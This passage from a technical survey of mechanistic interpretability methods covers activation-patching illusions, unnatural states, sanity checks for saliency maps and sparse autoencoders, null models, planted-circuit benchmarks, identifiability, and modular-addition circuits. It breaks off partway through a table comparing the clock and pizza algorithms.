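*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who found such backup behaviour in large language models.

### The dispute over patching a direction

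Patching a single direction can have the opposite problem and make an unused direction look important. If v is a direction of length 1, and pA and pB are the positions of inputs A and B along it, patching from A into B gives

h = hB + (pA − pB)v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that simply copies a number x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only h3 carries x to the output. Unit h1 varies with x but has no effect, while h2 could have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference in h1 changes both h1 and h2, so the hidden point moves from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching h3 also gives 5, so we cannot tell from the output which direction the network normally uses.

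Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where they used DAS to find a direction in the ninth MLP layer that seemed to encode which of the two names in an IOI sentence came first. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 47% on average, but patching all the layer's activations did not reduce it at all. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. If the direction were genuine, this should have made little difference, but the reduction shrank from 47% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the reduction was 141% before this step and 128% after it (above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average).

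In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how representations are spread over units, and argue that the test would reject even h3 in the copying network. After they remove the ineffective part of h3, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

This calculation leaves out a step. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining direction to length 1 before they patch. With that step the output is 5 again, so h3 passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because the copying network has only one output and the same direction remains in both cases, so the example cannot show whether the test works.

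Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments because the patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts often share a signal, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that each direction may work only for its own pair.

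The two groups agree about the residual stream, where patching one direction changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases. The best evidence for a problem in the MLP layer is that patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole layer. That effect cannot be what the layer normally contributes, although Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might contain two contributions that usually cancel out. Patching the whole layer is an easy way to check for this problem.

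### Unnatural states

Grant and colleagues showed that many interventions push a network into states it does not normally enter. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the disc. They proved that patching units between enough pairs of inputs produces such points for every shape except a box aligned with the units. They also measured shifts away from natural activations in language models after difference-in-means patching, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

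An unnatural state is harmless for most purposes if what is unusual about it does not affect later layers. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In an example by Grant and colleagues, adding a difference in means moves two inputs from class B to class A as intended, but one of them changes class only because a unit that is inactive for every natural input becomes active. An intervention can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing it in several.

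One possible way to look for misleading interventions is to measure how far the new activations are from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely activations normally vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch as misleading if the patch also has a large enough effect.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such distances on four language models in which they had planted hidden pathways. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a misleading success above a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and kind of pathway. The distance to the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62 and was often well below 0.5, so misleading interventions often stayed closer to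 natural activations than genuine ones did.

Their own method forces each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

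Directions found by optimisation are especially at risk. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. When the task was to match verbs to subjects, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen's check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This is only partly reassuring, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. It flagged about 30% of the successes in one experiment on verbs with Qwen2.5-7B, where DAS was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. These flagged cases may be natural examples of the problem, but Liu and Chen could not confirm this without knowing the model's true mechanism.

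### What to choose and report

The best baseline is usually an input that differs only in the property under study. If no such input exists, researchers can report results for zero, mean and resampled activations. They should also report how far the intervention moves the activations from their natural range. If they intervene on a learned direction, they should also report what happens when they patch the whole layer.

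It helps to report both the logit difference and how often the answer changes. Wu and colleagues point out that if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Counting only changed answers, however, misses parts of the network that share a signal with other parts.

Researchers should report an average effect along with the number of prompts, the spread of results, and the effect of changing random units or directions by the same amount. Repeating the whole analysis is also worthwhile. When Liu and Chen reran one configuration on a different graphics processor, several of their detection scores changed by up to 0.21.

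Directions and circuits need testing on new inputs too. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 new pairs to evaluate them. But the new pairs followed the same templates, so the evaluation does not test whether a circuit works for other wordings.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of this kind for the IOI task in GPT-2. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Another, found using sentences with filler text, scored 0.18 on those sentences and 0.33 on the two-person ones. Both circuits scored poorly even on the sentences used to find them, but the differences show how much faithfulness can depend on the wording of the prompts.

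## Calibrating the methods on networks whose answer is known

When an experiment on an ordinary network gives a surprising result, researchers often cannot tell whether the method or the explanation is wrong, because nobody knows the network's true mechanism. They therefore also test their methods on networks where they know the answer. Some of these networks have random weights and have learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in one is giving a false result. Others contain a mechanism that the researchers planted, which the method should find.

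### How saliency maps work

Researchers first made wide use of random networks to test saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image according to how much it mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2013, uses the gradient of a class's score S(x) with respect to the image x. The map's value for pixel i is ∂S/∂x(i), the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter.

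The gradient misses a pixel's effect if the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 without the input. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

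IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The values for all the pixels always add up to S(x) − S(x′).

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose both inputs are on, (1,1), in the small network that detects whether exactly one of them is on. With (0,0) as the baseline, the gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so both inputs get 0, as if neither mattered. With (0,1) as the baseline, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 0. Both results are correct, because each accounts for the change in output from its own baseline. The output for (1,1) is the same as for (0,0) and one less than for (0,1).

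Guided backpropagation also starts from the gradient, but sets its negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and sums them into a coarse heat map.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if the learning is undone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also trained smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so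 its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
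| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs of the values, but not when they used absolute values. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives a black background a value of zero whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients and several related methods do respond to random weights when this multiplication is left out.

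Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses neither a network nor training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees a neatly outlined bird in a saliency map may well think the map shows why the network answered "bird".

### Objections to the randomisation test

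A map can stay the same for reasons other than a faulty method. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, and an untrained network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side (an espresso and a baboon, for instance), and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. They give only a few example pictures and no measurements, but the examples are enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on what the network has learned.

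*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the test favours noisy maps. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with an index that depends on how their pixels vary together. Maps of random noise do not vary together, so they get almost the best possible score while explaining nothing. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradients pass the test.

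Their other objection concerns networks with only some layers randomised. If the early layers are intact and do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant whatever the later layers do, and a faithful map should still leave it out. In a network with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. This explains why good maps may change only slightly when the first few layers are randomised. It does not explain why guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map when every weight in Inception v3 was random, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

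Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and a method that fails on one task may still work on others. But if the maps for a photograph look the same with trained and random weights, a user cannot use them to find out what the network learned.

Binder and colleagues also point out that guided backpropagation does better than the gradient and integrated gradients when researchers cover parts of the image and check whether the score falls as the map predicts. A weakness of these tests is that the results can depend on what replaces the covered pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs by replacing the supposedly most important pixels first and measuring how fast the score fell. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was a single value, noise or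 a mixture of nearby pixels.

They proved that this happens even in linear models. Suppose the output is 2x1 + x2 and the input is (1, 4). Which method appears right depends on how we change the inputs. Replacing x1 with zero changes the output by 2, and replacing x2 with zero changes it by 4, so x2 matters more, as gradient × input indicates. If we instead add noise that averages 0.5, the average changes are 1 and 0.5, so x1 matters more, as the plain gradient indicates.

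The reverse test starts from an image made only of replacement values and adds the most important pixels first. It ranks the methods more consistently, but 80% of its score comes from images very unlike the network's training images. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image natural. They propose using an image synthesised with the feature-visualisation method MACO so that the network's second-to-last layer is inactive, which improves the trade-off between these two aims.

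### The dead salmon and a thousand tests

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. The analysis tests many places, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives.

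Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 units for a correlation with the sentiment of a sentence and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a hit. If none of the units is related to sentiment, about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 will be hits anyway. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00005, and keeps the chance of any false hits to at most 5%. It also discards real but weak effects, such as one with a p-value of 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of hits that are false.

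*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) repeats the demonstration on a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence, and computed the principal components. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). As with the salmon, the researchers left out the correction on purpose, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

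A probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and that result is harder to dismiss. A random network gives every occurrence of "terrible" the same random vector, and some trace of that vector survives the random layers. The probe can then learn which traces go with bad reviews. The activations therefore do contain the information the probe uses, but it did not come from training.

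To deal with such cases, the paper compares the trained network with many random ones. If T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get just below 0.05.

On 1,000 review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none significantly beat probes on the 100 random networks. These probes therefore provide no evidence that training helped, though BERT may still represent sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. The paper also used the small model Pythia-160M to re-examine Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that language models represent the locations of places. The word embeddings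 alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This figure fell to 38% after random layers and rose slightly after trained layers, so here the model does seem to add something.

### Which failures a null model can catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other data, settings or random seeds, or comes from many uncorrected tests.
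- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a single direction and the network uses a circle.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the measurement does not match the claim, as when a probe can read a property and the researcher concludes that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Null models help most with mismatches. The paper lists several kinds of null model because a network with entirely random weights differs from a trained one in too many ways to be a useful comparison for every question.

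| Null model | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Are individual units special, or only the arrangement of the points? |
| Partly trained network | Does the pattern appear early or late in training? |
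| Shuffled labels | Could the probe have fitted any labels? |

Several of these checks, such as rotating the activations or shuffling the labels, take little compute because researchers can reuse saved activations and don't have to retrain the network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce features with readable descriptions, but a readable description does not by itself show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the model before training, a version with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and the same but with the trained embeddings kept. As a control, they fed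 the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and then judged from each description whether the right words in a passage were highlighted (the fuzzing score). Heap and colleagues measured its success by the AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control was close to guessing, which shows that the score can come out low. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

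The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model activated on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe but shows nothing about what a model learns. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the trained model were spread over many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which suggests that they track something more abstract than a word.

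Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores. The first is that language may already be sparse, meaning that only a few of its many features are present at a time, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. If an embedding is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE can find just as well. The second is that random layers may create sparsity themselves, since small random networks made even Gaussian noise easier to rebuild from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

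Other results limit how far the finding extends. Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a concept often coincides with a rare word, whereas a knight fork in chess need not be rare or tied to any one move. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find only artefacts, and their entropy measure is evidence against this.

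Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and made the SAE partly random instead. In their most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the descriptions of this SAE's features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The partly random SAE also did as well as the ordinary one at changing one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

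However, a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it seems to. It lets a direction turn 37 degrees towards any target, which is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a target originally at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the score for whether a single feature can detect a concept barely fell. With 73,728 features, one will often match a concept by chance. The standard scores therefore do detect learning, but some do so poorly.

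### Planted features

A random network can show that a method finds things that aren't there. To test whether the method misses things, researchers need a network or dataset with a known answer. For SAEs, they can make artificial activations, each the sum of a few directions from a list, and check whether the SAE recovers the list.

Heap and colleagues did this with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was set to the right strength. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, because real SAEs usually have many times more features than the layer has dimensions. When all directions were equally common, one SAE design (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they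 explained about 67% of the variance.

When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can miss most of the directions and still reconstruct the activations fairly well because common directions dominate the explained variance. With the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of directions account for nearly 60% of all activations.

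The directions in this experiment were active independently of one another, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. That seems likely, but correlations might also help an SAE.

### Planted circuits

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, builds a whole algorithm into a network. The researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP blocks can do. Tracr converts the program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows where the network represents each variable. However, the weights look very different from those of a trained network because they were not learned.

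InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a collection of small transformers, each trained to follow a chosen circuit. Training swaps activations between inputs, as in an interchange intervention, and penalises the network if its output differs from what the program implemented by the circuit would give after the same swap. It also penalises any effect from parts of the network outside the circuit.

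*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that look inside language models. It includes a network with a planted circuit, trained on the IOI task, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance, and the benchmark scores the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it. The benchmark also includes four ordinary models with no known circuit, one of which is GPT-2 small. For these, it builds circuits of many sizes from the ranking and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average.

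| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from full faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, along activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, along inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
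| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a connection by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which is much faster than running the model again for every connection. Like the saliency methods, it is inaccurate where the output has levelled off, and averaging the gradient over several steps reduces the error. A learned mask is trained to select a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour. Information flow routes keep connections whose output closely resembles the input of the next part, without any intervention.

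The most surprising result is that patching each connection exactly did worse than guessing on the planted circuit, although it gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2. Its ranking still carries information, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither suggestion fully explains why the true connections tended to rank below the others. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little.

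The table also shows that measuring faithfulness is a poor substitute for checking against a known answer. Attribution patching with mean ablation gave one of the best rankings of the planted connections, but its circuits in GPT-2 were much less faithful than those from the other versions of attribution patching. This is partly because the benchmark measures faithfulness by patching from similar prompts, which favours methods that do the same.

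A second part of MIB tests methods for finding a variable, such as the carry in two-digit addition, in models where nobody planted it. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm and measure how often interchange interventions on the supposed variable give the answer the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, DAS scored 76%, neurons 63% and SAE features 54%. For the carry in the same model, DAS reached only 35% in its best layer and SAE features 44%. Perhaps the methods missed the carry, or perhaps the model does not add by carrying, and we would need a planted variable to tell which.

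*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. For circuits, combining several methods and filtering out connections of unstable importance helped. For variables, methods that learn a non-linear transformation of the activations improved the scores substantially. These gains should be checked against a null model before anyone relies on them, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Denis Sutter and colleagues in which interchange interventions with flexible enough transformations seemed to find algorithms even in random networks.

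### From planted networks to ordinary ones

A method that recovers a planted mechanism may still fail on an ordinary network. The two experiments with planted directions illustrate the risk, since SAEs succeeded with two directions per dimension but mostly failed with 32. Planted circuits are also easier to recover. InterpBench's training discourages the backup parts that complicate ablation in large language models, and its small networks each do one task. An ordinary model uses the same parts for thousands of tasks, and its method for any of them may not resemble a program a person would write.

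Failure on a planted network is usually more informative than success, because the method has failed under favourable conditions. The planted network may be unusual in a way that hurts one particular method, though, as could be the case for exact patching. Researchers can make the test more realistic by planting a mechanism in a full-size language model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. But such a model may also keep its own way of doing the task, in which case the researchers know only part of how it does the task.

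## Choosing between rival explanations of the same network

Without a planted mechanism to check against, researchers can only test an explanation, and a rival may pass the same tests.

Two explanations of the four-input network passed every interchange intervention. The first is that the network counts the inputs that are on (h1) and subtracts twice the overlap (h2). The second is that it computes OR minus AND, with OR ("at least one input is on") along the direction h1 − h2 and AND in h2. No other intervention on these units can distinguish them, because (h1 − h2) − h2 equals h1 − 2h2. For example, if we set h1 = 5 and h2 = 1, values that no input produces, the first explanation predicts 5 − 2 = 3 and the second predicts 4 − 1 = 3.

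Preferring the first explanation because each of its variables has its own unit relies on an assumption about how networks store information. These experiments don't test that assumption.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. In the model y = (a + b)x, measurements of x and y can determine the sum a + b, but never a and b separately. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. They count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

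They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each unit in these sub-networks as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off for its activation. In the four-input network, for example, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The labels also have to be consistent between layers. The AND label fails here because h2 is also an AND gate, so the output could not depend on whether one input is on. Each sub-network had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

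Their other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions always gave the output the algorithm predicted. It found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

The total of 85 sub-networks probably exaggerates the problem, because a sub-network can give the right answers alone without being what the full network relies on. A stricter test, such as causal scrubbing, might eliminate many of them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed an intervention test.

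When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model has far more units than these networks but also far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

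*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. If the evidence is too weak to exclude some explanations, it helps to restrict which ones are allowed. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, researchers need more targeted interventions.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers using interchange interventions usually look for a variable in certain units or along certain directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, then, under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that for every possible output,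 some setting of each layer's activations produces it.

This is because a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and after the swap choose activations that lead to the predicted output. This only requires that the network's activations still identify the input. The theorem does not cover the four-input network, whose hidden layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same activations, so no map could make "x1 is on" fit as a variable there.

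Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models given the IOI task, which is to complete a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some of these false matches. The theorem also doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case whether that assumption is reasonable.

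### Bounds on faithfulness and tests of equivalence

Mathematical guarantees can also limit how wrong an explanation is. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study SAEs and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP block. Researchers read features from these stand-ins, so it matters how closely they follow the model. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, construct a region around its activations that covers rewordings with synonyms, and ask for the smallest δ such that

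|model's value − stand-in's value| ≤ δ

for every number in the layer and every point in the region. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, and a verification program proves an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. Further training designed to reduce the upper limit cut it by about 90% for one SAE.

Replacing a single word with a synonym could also change many of the features. In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features stayed the same. The SAE may not account for all of this change, since the substitutions also altered the model's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases. The proofs cover one layer at a time. A small δ is good evidence that a dictionary of features is a faithful stand-in, but two dictionaries with different features could both have a small δ.

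Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an explanation, whatever it is, which may be an easier question to answer. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then measure how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if a variant of network A is as likely to resemble network B as to resemble A, and 0 if variants always resemble their own originals more than the other network.

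Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the IOI task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But to make variants of these language models, Sun and Toneva needed to know which parts lay outside the circuit, so any error in identifying the circuit could affect the score.

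### Addition on a circle

A series of studies on small networks, beginning with addition modulo a prime number, shows how researchers have chosen between explanations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 makes 7. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples.) The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got almost all the others right.

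The first clue was a pattern in the embeddings. Each entry of the embedding has one value for each of the 113 numbers, and these values can be broken down into waves with the Fourier transform. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency k places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds two numbers by adding their angles, using

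cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine of the sum of these angles is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

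With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, which scores 1 at every frequency. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the two frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 0.01 and the right answer's is 2.

The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Ablations then tested whether the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. In the MLP layer, keeping only the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the five frequencies halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Nanda and colleagues could also use the five frequencies to follow the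 circuit forming during training, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. Barez and colleagues think researchers have demonstrated this use of an explanation most completely in grokking.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learned a different algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. The embeddings formed circles in both of the networks they examined most closely, one of each kind, so a map of the embeddings could not show which algorithm a network used.

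They call the method of adding angles the clock. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls. The scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Three sums on an ordinary clock face, all with the answer 2, show the difference:

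| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
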